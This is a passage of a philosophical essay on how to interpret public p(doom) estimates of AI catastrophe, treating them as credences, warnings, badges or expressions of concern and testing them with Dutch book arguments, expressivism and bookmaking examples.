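In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his 10–20% figure was not grounded in science. Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview the following month. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Nobody would get on a bus, he said, if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. 凤凰网's report on the interview, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), adds that he said the number was meant to show that the risk is serious, even though nobody knows how serious.

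This statement makes it unusually clear that a speaker used a p(doom) to warn people. However, the bus example works only if 10% is roughly right. People board buses every day knowing that there is a very small chance of a crash. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm times its size exceeds the burden of the precaution. If a crash would be 1,000 times as bad as having to walk, it makes sense to walk once the chance of a crash is above 0.1%. A warning is misleading if the speaker's own credence is below that threshold, but many different credences lie above it.

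A listener can test whether a number is meant as a warning by replacing it with another that is about equally frightening. Hinton's argument about the bus works just as well at 5% or 20%. Someone who wanted to report a credence of 10% would correct a listener who wrote down 20%. Hinton's answer to Huang suggests he wouldn't much mind 20%, but his answer to the BBC suggests he would object to 1%. He seems to have a rough credence and to use the number mainly as a warning.

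Warnings are also often conditional. Searle thought most of them probably had the form "if you do not do this, that will happen". Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if companies carry on as they are and at 5% if governments slow them down, and is 90% sure that governments will. Their overall credence is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%. To persuade governments to act, they would naturally mention the 60%, since the 10.5% is calculated on the assumption that governments will probably heed the warning. Both are credences, and a listener can tell which one is meant by asking what the speaker has assumed about how others will respond.

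The If Anyone Builds It page objects to a single p(doom) for much the same reason. One person may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. If everyone gives a high figure for the second reason, listeners who assume the first may give up on averting a preventable disaster.

### Asteroids, oxygen and strings of nines

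Some figures at both ends of the scale are too extreme to take literally. LeCun put the chance of AI doom at "under 0.01%" and said it was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. By that estimate, LeCun's comparison implies a p(doom) below 0.0001%, a limit a hundred times lower than 0.01% but consistent with it. LeCun calls any such estimate a wild guess, yet if he gave superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, he would have to be confident that the chance of it then wiping us out within the century was below one in 500,000.

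Grady Booch, an American software engineer, made an even more extreme comparison in December 2023, when he equated p(doom) with the chance that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move to a corner and suffocate him. A room of 40 cubic metres contains roughly 2 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each has about a one in eight chance of being in a given eighth of the room, the chance that they are all there at once begins with a decimal point and more than 10²⁶ zeros. Booch can hardly have believed the probability was that low, since he would have had to be surer about the future of a technology than about having understood the question. He was exaggerating to convey that the danger isn't worth worrying about.

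Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence, has given figures from 99.9% to 99.999999%. These percentages look close, but the odds they represent range from 999 to 1 to about 100 million to 1. He argues for being nearly certain by comparing a superintelligence that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out. But he can't be much surer of doom than he is of this argument. Suppose he thinks humanity would have an even chance of surviving if the argument were wrong. To believe the 99.999999% figure, he would have to put the chance that it's wrong at one in 50 million or less. He would also have to be almost as sure that someone will build superintelligence.

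Even people who expect the worst object to figures like these. Hinton once attributed 99.999% confidence to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, corrects Hinton and calls that figure "an insane degree of confidence".

One test for exaggeration is whether the speaker would care if the figure were ten times less extreme. A forecaster who means 0.01% would consider 0.1% a serious mistake. Yampolskiy, by contrast, is willing to give figures whose odds differ by a factor of 100,000, so most of his nines are probably for emphasis, as are most of Booch's zeros.

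Both men may have been sincere. Each seems to believe a weaker version of what he said. One thinks AI will almost certainly destroy us, and the other thinks it almost certainly won't, judging by their statements. A critic can check these weaker claims against each man's other figures. It would be unfair to hold Booch to a decimal with 10²⁶ zeros, but if he also gave a 5% chance to an AI takeover that kills everyone, exaggeration wouldn't explain the conflict.

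### Badges and cheering

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces Yudkowsky's complaint about p(doom) in full. He had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and just as they seemed to listen, they invented p(doom) and traded that instead. He described timelines as a "marker of personal identity" and thought p(doom) filled the same psychological role, writing that it actually functioned socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

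Yudkowsky also objected that a figure is useful only if it comes with an assumption about what people will do about the danger. He added that two people may give the same figure for completely different reasons, and that most people have had no training in expressing their beliefs as probabilities. He suggested asking people instead what minimum policy would prevent extinction. One person replied that p(doom) had grown out of Yudkowsky's essay *Death with Dignity*, which treated humanity's chances of success as remote. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number. Lists of p(doom)s nevertheless include him, at over 95%.

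Some evidence supports his description. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls p(doom) a former inside joke and says that in the AI world "everyone has their number". *If Anyone Builds It* compares exchanging these numbers to swapping baseball cards. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint, one participant disliked how often people with high figures say that people with low ones should be ignored, and vice versa. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who put doom at 70% in 2023, thought that people below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". People who could lose their colleagues' respect over a number have a reason to choose it with those colleagues in mind.

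To tell a badge from a credence report, a critic can look at what makes the number change. Someone reporting a credence should be able to name evidence that would move it, and should give about the same figure to friends, to opponents and on an anonymous questionnaire. A badge is more likely to change when the person joins a different group. But people also learn from their colleagues, so a researcher who joins an alarmed team and doubles their p(doom) may have heard good arguments there. A badge can also be accurate, since a person may be proud of saying 80% and have a credence of 0.8.

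The same test applies to sceptics. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, appears on lists with a p(doom) of 0%. That figure shows which side he is on, and taken literally it means no evidence could raise it. But it could also be a sincere estimate rounded to the nearest percent, since Andreessen has argued that AI is only code and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

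In *Political Disagreement or Partisan Badmouthing?* (2021), the philosopher Michael Hannon argues that many political claims that sound factual are really ways of cheering for one's own side or badmouthing the other. When one partisan calls a leader a crook and another calls the same leader a hero, they may not disagree about what the leader did. On this account, a fact-checker who corrects them mistakes cheering or booing for a factual claim. If p(doom) works in this way, "99%" could be a way of booing AI companies and "0%" a way of booing the people who warn about them. Criticizing the 99% for not fitting a timeline would then be misplaced, because the number wasn't meant to report a belief.

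Hannon's account best fits claims that people lose nothing by making, as when a supporter calls the other side crooks. Some people who warn about AI, however, have made sacrifices to do so. Coxon left Anthropic weeks before its stock market listing, and Hinton left Google in 2023, partly so that he could speak freely about the risks. These sacrifices suggest that their concern is real, but they are weaker evidence for any particular number, and Coxon didn't give one. People can also support their side with claims they believe, so showing that a number pleases the speaker's side doesn't show that the speaker doesn't believe it.

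### Numbers produced on request

Many people have stated a p(doom) only because an interviewer asked for one. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100. Krakovna said that 2100 was very far away, given how fast the technology was moving, and then answered "off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered a similar question in 2011 with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

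Leike's range of 10–90% is an even weaker case. The interviewer said they had never tried very hard to pin down their own p(doom) but guessed it was between 10% and 90%. Leike replied that he would probably give that range too, but he might have agreed just as readily with 5–80%.

Some people refuse to answer. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, Hinton laughed when an interviewer asked for a figure and placed it between "naught percent and 100 percent". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, once declined because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they were. If either had given a number just to be obliging, it would have been added to the lists without telling listeners any more about what he believed.

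The obvious way to test whether a number reports a belief is to repeat the question, ideally after the person has forgotten their first answer. Some variation, like the daily swings that Christiano expected in his own answers, is compatible with a stable credence. But if someone says 20% after hearing "Is it more than 10%?" and 70% after hearing "Is it more than 60%?", they probably had no settled credence before the question. If so, the two answers show that the person should have said "I don't know", which is a different criticism from saying that their credences are incoherent.

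People can also use a round number to express a vaguer thought. One forum commenter suspected that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule a catastrophe out, and asked why so few of them say one in a thousand instead. If that is right, some of the survey respondents who answered 5% had no particular reason to choose it over 1% or 8%.

Even a carefully derived total can contain numbers that its author made up because the method required them. Robins published each step behind his 2.76%, so his total is as good a candidate for a credence report as any. But he gave a 30% chance to the claim that intelligence produces moral goodness, while admitting that the subject was far outside his area.

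### The case for reading the numbers as beliefs

Many people who use p(doom) accept some of these complaints but still think the number shows what a speaker believes. Shapira, who regularly asks his podcast guests for their p(doom), replied to one critic that the answer may give only about one bit of useful information, but that this bit is important because it shows whether the guest's estimate is between 10% and 90% or the guest is very confident either way. By his estimate, more than a third of his guests reject that range, either by giving a figure like 0.1% or by arguing about the nature of probability.

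A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests are outside the range, the answer gives 0.92 bits, so Shapira's "about 1 bit" is accurate as long as every guest reports a credence. If a fifth of the guests inside the range and a fifth of those outside it instead give an expressive figure that belongs on the other side, perhaps because they want to sound alarming or sensible, the information falls to 0.25 bits.

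Shapira's one question is also not enough for his main example, a debate between Tegmark, who put the probability at over 90%, and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who put it at under 0.1%. Shapira thought these two figures explained most of their disagreement about policy. But both figures are outside the 10–90% range, so they count as the same answer unless listeners also learn which end each man is at.

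*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes how the number can help in conversation. If an employee of an AI company says less than 1%, the author concludes that they probably don't know the arguments and may explain them. If the employee says 80%, the two can go straight to discussing what someone in that job should do. The author's own figure is about 80%, but they admit to being poorly calibrated on such questions, so things they call 80% likely may happen much more or less often than that. This makes the figure unreliable as a forecast, but it can still be a sincere report of what the author believes. A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* relays a point from Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that people otherwise tend to treat doom as a yes-or-no matter, so getting them to argue about a range is already progress.

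Harford is less sure that exchanging numbers is a good way to begin. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form it would take. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have helped them foresee laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two people could both say 30% while one expects a sudden takeover and the other a slow loss of control.

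Defenders who say that p(doom) reveals a belief can't also excuse incoherence by saying that the number doesn't report one. If it shows even roughly how likely the speaker thinks doom is, it is a coarse report of their credence, and their other probabilities have to be consistent with it.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint, one defender of using numbers said an obvious advantage is that different numbers can be checked for consistency. Another participant distrusted that kind of arithmetic, arguing that a number summarises someone's thoughts as a concluding sentence summarises an essay, and nobody writes a conclusion so that readers can manipulate its grammar. That is a good reason not to trust the second decimal place, but if two of a person's numbers contradict each other, at least one of them is still a bad summary of what that person thinks.

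Hubinger's post is the best evidence for a literal reading. He wrote "earnestly," which would be a strange word to use if he were cheering or exaggerating. He also gave a reason for concern. According to Axios, he said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Someone who only wanted to show loyalty to his employer would probably not have mentioned that.

However, "earnestly" applies to the belief that AI could kill all humans, which someone with a credence of 2% might also hold. The 10% comes in the next sentence, after "I personally think". "Personally" may mean that Hubinger was not speaking for Anthropic. It may also mean that he was giving an independent impression, in which case his all-things-considered credence could be below 10%, as Hinton's is far below 50%. But he would still have been reporting what his own reasoning led him to believe. If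 that reasoning had also led him to state a timeline inconsistent with the 10%, his defenders could not easily reply that he never meant the 10%.

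## Whether fear and concern must obey the rules of probability

People who say that a p(doom) only "expressed" something could mean that it expressed a credence or a feeling. Expressivists about probability mean a credence, so their theory doesn't excuse incoherence. Expressing a feeling is a better excuse, because fear and concern don't have to follow all the rules that credences follow.

### Voicing a credence without describing it

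Credal expressivism, or probabilistic expressivism, holds that words like "might" and "probably" express the speaker's credences, much as "Ouch!" expresses pain. "Ouch!" can't be false, whereas "I am in pain" can be, because it describes the pain. Someone who says "It's probably raining" likewise expresses a high credence in rain without describing their own mind or any extra fact about the weather. The philosophers Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss have both developed versions of this view.

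Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* gives two of the arguments for expressivism. One uses Yalcin's example of a dog, Fido, who believes his owner might give him a bone. To believe this, Fido needs only some credence in getting the bone, not beliefs about what his information rules out. The other argument is about disagreement. If you say it might be raining and I disagree, I am not denying that your information leaves rain open. Similarly, when LeCun puts AI doom under 0.01% and Hinton puts it at 10–20%, they disagree about AI, not about what Hinton believes.

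On this view, "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" expresses a credence of 0.1. The rules of probability apply to that credence however the speaker conveys it. The researcher who gave 30% for extinction by 2036 and 20% for superhuman AI by then would have expressed two credences that a coherent person could not hold together. The figure is also a credence report, because listeners learn the speaker's credence from it, even though the sentence doesn't describe the speaker's mind.

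Other theories of credence don't help the researcher either. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that credences are beliefs about evidential probabilities, meaning how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. The researcher would then believe something impossible, that the evidence supports extinction by superhuman AI more strongly than it supports the AI's existence. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) rejects the idea that credences are beliefs about one's own confidence, partly because a woman who is half confident that her package has arrived is thinking about the package, not herself.

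### Concern as probability times badness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* uses a die to illustrate the rule about entailment. You should not think the die more likely to land on six than on an even number. But suppose you lose £60 on a six, win £20 on a two or a four, and break even on an odd number. Your expected loss is 60/6 = £10 from a six and (60 − 20 − 20)/6 = £3.33 from an even number, so you can sensibly worry more about a six than about an even number.

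The same can happen with AI. Let A again be the proposition that someone builds superhuman AI by 2036, and D the proposition that it kills everyone by then. Suppose a person's concern about each is its probability times its badness. If A has a probability of 0.5 and a badness of 1, their concern about it is 0.5. If D has a probability of 0.1 and a badness of 10, their concern about it is 1.0. They are more concerned about D than about A, although D cannot happen without A. A credence of 1.0 in D and 0.5 in A would be incoherent, but these levels of concern are not a mistake. Parents likewise worry more about a child drowning in a lake than about the child going to the lake.

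D is one of the ways A could turn out. If the badness of A is an average over all of those ways, the example assumes that the others are good enough to bring the average down to 1.

| Outcome | Probability | Badness | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives and kills everyone (D) | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Superhuman AI arrives and people survive | 0.4 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Superhuman AI arrives (A) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

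A negative badness means the outcome is good. If this person thought surviving alongside superhuman AI would be neither good nor bad, their concern about A would rise to 1.0, the same as for D. If they thought it would be bad, A would concern them more than D. So someone who sees nothing good in superhuman AI can rank D above A only by leaving extinction out of the badness of A, for example by counting only the jobs lost when the AI arrives.

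Concern of this kind therefore follows one rule of probability, which is that the levels for outcomes that don't overlap add up, as 1.0 and −0.5 do in the table. But a level of concern can be negative or higher than 1, and the levels for A and "not A" need not sum to 1.

Yalcin has proposed something similar for the word "ought". On this view, which *Bayesian Expressivism* (2012) calls expectation expressivism, such language typically expresses expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. "We ought to pause AI development" might then express a higher expected utility for pausing than for carrying on. This state depends on the speaker's credences, though it is not itself a credence. Once the speaker has settled how likely and how good each outcome is, the expected utility is fixed.

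A percentage is a poor way to state concern, because concern has no natural unit. Badness scores of 10 and 100 would represent the person in the example just as well as 1 and 10, but their concern about D would then be 10, or "1,000%". Beddor doubts that people can talk meaningfully about a 0.8 degree of desire or disapproval.

This also makes incoherence too easy to excuse. Suppose the researcher's 20% for superhuman AI was a credence and the 30% for extinction was a level of concern. If extinction has a badness of 10, the credence behind the 30% is 3%. If it has a badness of 1,000, the credence is 0.03%. Any badness of 1.5 or more makes the researcher coherent, because the credence in extinction is then no higher than the 20% for superhuman AI. But listeners can then learn almost nothing from the 30% about how likely extinction is.

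Concern may still be out of proportion. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a disaster caused by AI and a 1% chance to an equally deadly pandemic, but is ten times as worried about AI. A critic can ask why. If the person answers that humanity would recover from the pandemic but not from the AI disaster, they think the AI disaster is worse, and the extra worry may be reasonable. Arithmetic alone can't settle that argument, because it is about what matters. People's fear may also not follow probability times badness at all.

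### Feelings that pull in opposite directions

A person can also have strong feelings for and against the same thing. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Makins, 2021) takes an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which Leontius passes some corpses and badly wants to look at them but is also disgusted and wants to turn away. For a long time psychologists measured attitudes on one scale from negative to positive, which would have put Leontius in the middle with people who don't care either way. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately, which made it possible to tell ambivalence from indifference.

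An AI researcher might similarly rate both their hope for superhuman AI and their fear of it at 8 out of 10. Credences of 0.8 that it will go well and 0.8 that it won't would be incoherent, but the hope and the fear can coexist. Beddor cites Barry Maguire's argument that reasons for feelings don't outweigh each other as reasons for belief do. When a loved one dies after long suffering, the reasons for relief don't cancel the reasons for distress. Maguire thinks this casts doubt on whether there are reasons for feelings at all. If there are none, a critic who calls someone's fear disproportionate has even less basis for doing so.

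Plans must meet a stricter standard of consistency than desires. According to Beddor, you can coherently want to spend the afternoon at the library and also want to stay at home, but you can't coherently plan to do both. Some people who state a probability to show allegiance may be expressing a commitment and not just a feeling. Someone who says "99%" to one audience to commit themselves to stopping AI development, and "1%" to another to commit themselves to speeding it up, has conflicting plans even if neither number was a credence.

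The philosopher Simon Goldstein goes further and argues that degrees of planning should obey the rules of probability. He starts from an account on which planning to do something is being disposed to do it, to look for ways to do it, and to avoid reconsidering it. The degree of the plan is the share of relevant situations in which the person behaves this way. This share can't be negative, and it should be 100% for something the person can't fail to do, since there is nothing to arrange or reconsider. He also argues that a rational person's degree of planning to do one of several things should be the sum of their degrees for each.

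The last step is the easiest to doubt. An engineer could be fully decided on leaving an AI company in either March or April without having started to choose between them. The plan to leave in one of the two months is then at 100%, while the plans for March and April are each at or near zero. Goldstein could reply that in each situation the engineer will leave in one month or the other, and should have a matching degree of planning now, but that makes the degree look more like a prediction than a plan. Even if the argument works, it covers only plans for what the engineer will do, and someone who states a 10% p(doom) is not stating a plan, to degree 0.1, for AI to kill everyone.

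### Staffel and uncertainty about what counts as doom

Philosophers have worked out much of this while discussing moral judgements, and some of their work applies directly to p(doom) because "catastrophe" can be partly a moral word. Suppose someone gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 40% chance of running the world while people live comfortably but decide nothing important. They are 50% confident that the second future would be a catastrophe, and they expect things to go well otherwise. Their p(doom) should be 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 25%. It would be 5% if they were certain the comfortable future was acceptable, and 45% if they were certain it was a catastrophe.

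*Bayesian Variations* (Vallinder, 2018) provides a way to represent such a claim. A person assigns probabilities to pairs, each consisting of a way the world might be and a moral theory that might be correct, rather than only to ways the world might be. "AI will cause a catastrophe" is true in every pair where everyone dies, and in those pairs where people live under AI and the theory condemns living that way. All the usual rules of probability apply to the pairs.

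This assumes that moral judgements are beliefs. Moral expressivists think that "stealing is wrong" instead expresses something more like disapproval. If they are right, the 0.5 in the calculation is not a credence in a moral fact, and they need to explain why anyone may multiply it by 0.4.

Treating the 0.5 as a measure of how strongly a person disapproves faces a problem that Michael Smith raised in 2002. Moral judgements vary both in certitude (how confident the person is) and in importance (how good or bad they take the thing to be). As Makins notes, someone can be equally confident that lying and torture are wrong while thinking torture much worse. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Metaethical Implications*, describe a person who has little confidence that living autonomously is of great value and much more confidence that bodily pleasure is of moderate value. A single strength of disapproval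 or desire can't represent both certitude and importance. A p(doom) that tracks concern has the same problem, since a 1% chance of something with a badness of 100 and a 50% chance of something with a badness of 2 both give a concern of 1.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some forms of expressivism can capture both how confident someone is that an act is wrong and how wrong they think it is. One way, as Beddor describes this work, is to use two attitudes, approval and blame. For example, being confident that eating meat is slightly wrong means strongly approving of mild blame for it, and being unsure whether it is very wrong means moderately approving of severe blame.

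Julia Staffel, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, describes two further tasks for expressivists in *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism* (2019). According to Staffel's summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, they must find an attitude that comes in degrees and could represent uncertainty, and then defend rules of rationality for those degrees. Staffel suggests degrees of "being for", a notion from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Someone who is half sure that stealing is wrong is, to degree 0.5, for blaming people for stealing. Schroeder treats ordinary beliefs in the same way, so someone half sure that a coin will land heads is, to degree 0.5, for proceeding as if it will.

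Giving an attitude a degree of 0.5 doesn't show that its degrees must obey the rules of probability. Someone might be for blaming thieves to degree 0.5 and for not blaming them to degree 0.9, and the expressivist has to explain what is wrong with that. Staffel examines whether the betting and accuracy arguments still work when the judgements are attitudes. Each argument requires something different of the attitude.

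The betting argument applies only if the attitude determines which prices for bets are fair. Suppose a person is for, to degree 0.5, proceeding as if a coin will land heads, and this makes 50p a fair price for a bet that pays £1 on heads. Then incoherent degrees of the attitude lead to sure losses just as incoherent credences do, whatever the attitude is called. Bets on moral claims seem harder to settle, but Vallinder replies that nobody could settle a bet on how fast the universe will expand after all intelligent life has died, either, and that people can imagine God announcing the answer in both cases.

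The accuracy argument requires a truth that the degree can be close to, and expressivists often deny that there are moral facts. Some say that calling "stealing is wrong" true adds nothing to saying that stealing is wrong. They can then score a person's moral judgements for accuracy, but the scorer must rely on their own moral attitudes to decide which judgements are true. Vallinder concludes that if moral judgements are beliefs, both arguments work about as well for moral claims as for factual ones, and leaves open whether "accuracy" has a workable expressivist meaning.

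Vallinder also considers arguments that start from a person's preferences. A theorem shows that if the preferences meet certain conditions, such as not being circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), the person can be represented as having coherent credences and a scale of value, and as always preferring the option with the higher expected value. Vallinder finds this argument the weakest for moral uncertainty, because it implies that people can always compare how much is at stake according to different moral theories.

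The betting and accuracy arguments don't apply to fear of extinction by AI, even though, unlike with a moral judgement, there is a fact about whether AI will kill everyone. A concern of 1.0 about D doesn't make £1 a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if D happens. The fear also isn't an estimate that the outcome could prove inaccurate. Someone who feared a house fire and never had one may have been exactly as afraid as they should have been. The argument from preferences does apply to frightened people, because they still have to choose whether to buy insurance or change jobs. But it requires only the credences behind their choices to be coherent, not their levels of fear.

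### One figure for a belief and a worry

Many stated figures probably convey both a credence and a worry. Carr's *Ecumenical Expressivism Ecumenicized* discusses Michael Ridge's theory that moral statements do something similar, expressing a belief and a desire-like attitude together. Likewise, someone who says "The bloody train is late again" is both venting annoyance and claiming that the train is late. If the train is on time, the speaker is wrong, even if the annoyance is sincere.

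If Hubinger's "more than 10%" both reported a credence and voiced alarm, the credence still has to be consistent with Hubinger's other credences, including any about timelines, though the alarm doesn't. The alarm is no defence against a charge of incoherence, because it didn't change the number.

Worry sometimes raises the probability a person states. Someone whose credence is 5% might say "10%" because 5% doesn't sound as serious as they feel. If the researcher doubled only the extinction figure, their 30% reflected a credence of 15%, which is compatible with a 20% chance of superhuman AI by the same date. But if they doubled both figures, their credences were 15% and 10%, which still conflict. The defence therefore works only if worry multiplied the extinction figure by at least one and a half times as much as it multiplied the timeline figure. That is possible, since extinction is the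 more frightening of the two, but defenders need some evidence that it happened.

Exaggeration explains other conflicts more easily. Someone who gives a 60% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and a 60% chance that it won't has broken the rule that the two must sum to 100%. If they inflated both figures by a fifth, their actual credences were 50% and 50%, which are coherent.

Worry can also affect which number a person states when their credence is vague. Someone who can't choose between 5% and 15% might say "15%" in a warning and "5%" when planning their pension. A critic then has to test the whole range against the person's other estimates, not just the number they stated.

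People sometimes use percentages without meaning a probability. "I'm behind you 110%" expresses loyalty, and nobody objects that a probability can't exceed 1, because the impossible number makes the meaning clear. But a p(doom) of 10% looks like a probability, and it alarms people because they take it for one. Hinton's comparison with a bus depends on that reading. Speakers who rely on the ordinary meaning of a percentage to frighten people can't easily disown that meaning when someone compares the number with their timeline.

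People who state a probability to express concern could say how worried they are instead. Someone who told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they were very concerned about AI threatening human survival can also think superhuman AI is unlikely in their lifetime without contradicting themselves. If they had expressed the same concern as a 60% chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone in their lifetime, a critic could reasonably have asked how that could be more likely than superhuman AI being built in that time.

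## The Dutch book argument, premise by premise

The researcher from the opening example put D (superhuman AI kills everyone by 2036) at 30% and A (someone builds superhuman AI by then) at 20%. A critic can try to make a Dutch book against the researcher, which is a set of bets that together are sure to lose the researcher money. Suppose these figures are also the researcher's fair prices, so the researcher would take either side of a bet at them. The critic then sells the researcher a ticket on D for $30 and buys a ticket on A from the researcher for $20. Each ticket pays its holder $100 if the event happens.

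| Outcome | Ticket prices | Ticket on D | Ticket on A | Researcher's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives and kills everyone | −$10 | +$100 | −$100 | −$10 |
| Superhuman AI arrives and people survive | −$10 | $0 | −$100 | −$110 |
| Nobody builds superhuman AI | −$10 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

The researcher starts $10 down and can't win it back, because whenever the ticket on D pays out, the researcher owes the same amount on the ticket on A.

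To conclude from this table that the researcher is irrational, a critic needs four premises.

1. The stated figures are the researcher's credences.
2. A credence fixes a fair price, so a credence of 0.30 in D makes $30 a fair price for a $100 ticket on it.
3. Prices add, so someone who would accept each bet separately should accept them together.
4. A sure loss shows a defect of reason.

The textbook argument has no premise about stated figures. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, takes a person's credences as given and assumes that they match the person's betting prices. A critic of someone's p(doom) has only what the person said, and so needs a further premise that the stated figure reports the person's credence. The expressive reply denies that premise. If the researcher said "30%" to alarm people, the table shows what would happen to somebody with those credences, but the researcher may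 not have them.

### The theorem behind the table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that if someone's prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. For each of three basic rules, the proof gives bets that exploit a person who breaks it.

Probabilities can't be negative. Someone who puts a negative price on a ticket will pay another person to take it, and may then have to pay out on it too. A certainty has a probability of 1. Someone who prices a $100 ticket on a certainty at $95 will sell it for $95 and then have to pay out $100, and someone who prices it at $105 will buy it for $105 and get back only $100.

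The remaining rule is that if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, imagines a bookmaker who trades contracts that each pay a pound of gold. The bookmaker values a contract on the horse Stewball and a contract on the horse Molly at one ounce each, but a contract on either horse winning at four ounces. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces and sell the bookmaker the combined one for four. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so the customer keeps two ounces and can repeat the trade.

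The researcher's prices, taken together, break these rules. A ticket on A pays exactly as much as a ticket on D and a ticket on "A without D" pay together. If prices add, the ticket on "A without D" must be worth $20 − $30 = −$10, which matches the impossible −10% that the researcher's figures implied for survival.

The argument also needs the converse, that coherent prices never allow a Dutch book. Otherwise, people who followed the rules might be no better off. Hájek points out that everyone who breaks the rules of probability will eventually die, but that is no reason to follow them, since everyone who follows them will die too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955.

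It holds because, if prices match a coherent set of probabilities, each bet has an average gain of zero by those probabilities, and so does any collection of bets. A collection that loses in every outcome would have a negative average, so no such collection is possible at those prices. Suppose the researcher lowers D to $10, keeps A at $20, and makes the same two trades. They gain $10 if D happens, lose $90 if A happens without D, and gain $10 if neither happens. By their own probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for these outcomes, their average gain is $1 − $9 + $8 = $0.

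### Ramsey's credences and de Finetti's prices

The argument had two founders, who disagreed about its subject. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched it in 1926. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, Ramsey wrote that if anyone's "mental condition violated these laws" of probability, their choices would depend on the precise form in which someone offered them the options. On this view, the fault is in the person's mind, and the cunning bettor, whom Skyrms calls a dramatic device, only exposes it.

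The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti applied coherence to announced prices. Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, discusses de Finetti's 1974 definition. A person has to name a price for a bet, and an opponent then chooses the size of the stake and which side the person takes. De Finetti defined the person's probability as the price they would name under these conditions.

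The opponent chooses whether the person naming the price will buy or sell the bet, which gives that person a reason to name a price they think is fair. If they knew they would be selling, they would name a very high price, and if they knew they would be buying, a very low one. A podcast guest who states a p(doom) doesn't have to trade on it, so they don't have this incentive and may be tempted to give the number that will make the best headline.

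On either approach, the Dutch book argument doesn't apply directly to a number announced with no offer to bet. On Ramsey's approach, the number matters only as evidence of a credence, so if the researcher's 30% exaggerated a credence of 0.15, a critic has to test the 0.15. On de Finetti's, the 30% isn't a price, because the researcher has no obligation to trade at $30. Elliot also quotes de Finetti as saying that "one must" be coherent only "if one wishes to avoid these particular objective consequences", and someone who takes no bets avoids the losses anyway.

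De Finetti's approach, however, is harsher on the expressive speaker when there is an offer to bet. If the researcher publicly offers to buy or sell any number of tickets at $30 and $20, they can lose at least $10 on every pair, even if they picked both numbers to express concern or frighten people.

Elliot argues that even de Finetti's arrangement often fails to reveal what people think, because they can guess which side the opponent will choose. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.5 in A thinks it 80% likely that the opponent doubts superhuman AI is near and will want to sell them the ticket. If they name $40 instead of $50, they save $10 when they buy and lose $10 when they sell, for an average gain of 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $10 = $6. Their stated 40% can be coherent with everything else they say and still be insincere. By 1979, de Finetti had given up defining probability by bets and preferred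 to score people's numbers for accuracy.

### Odds of 1.90 on both sides

Bookmakers routinely profit from posting odds that imply incoherent probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each player in a tennis match, so that a winning £10 bet returns £19. Odds of 1.90 imply a probability of 1/1.90 = 52.6%. The two probabilities therefore add up to 105.3%, although exactly one player will win.

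A customer who tries to exploit this by betting £10 on each player pays £20 and gets back £19. The bookmaker may well think each player has a 50% chance, but has shortened the odds to make a profit. The bookmaker would lose money at the same prices if customers could take the other side. They could sell the bookmaker a ticket on each player for £52.63 that pays £100 if that player wins, collect about £105, and pay out £100. But bookmakers don't offer to buy bets at the prices they sell them for.

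Skyrms goes further and argues that a bookmaker who knows the customers may do best by posting odds that are far from the bookmaker's own credences, or even incoherent. Anyone who took incoherent posted odds to be the bookmaker's credences would wrongly conclude that the bookmaker's credences were incoherent.

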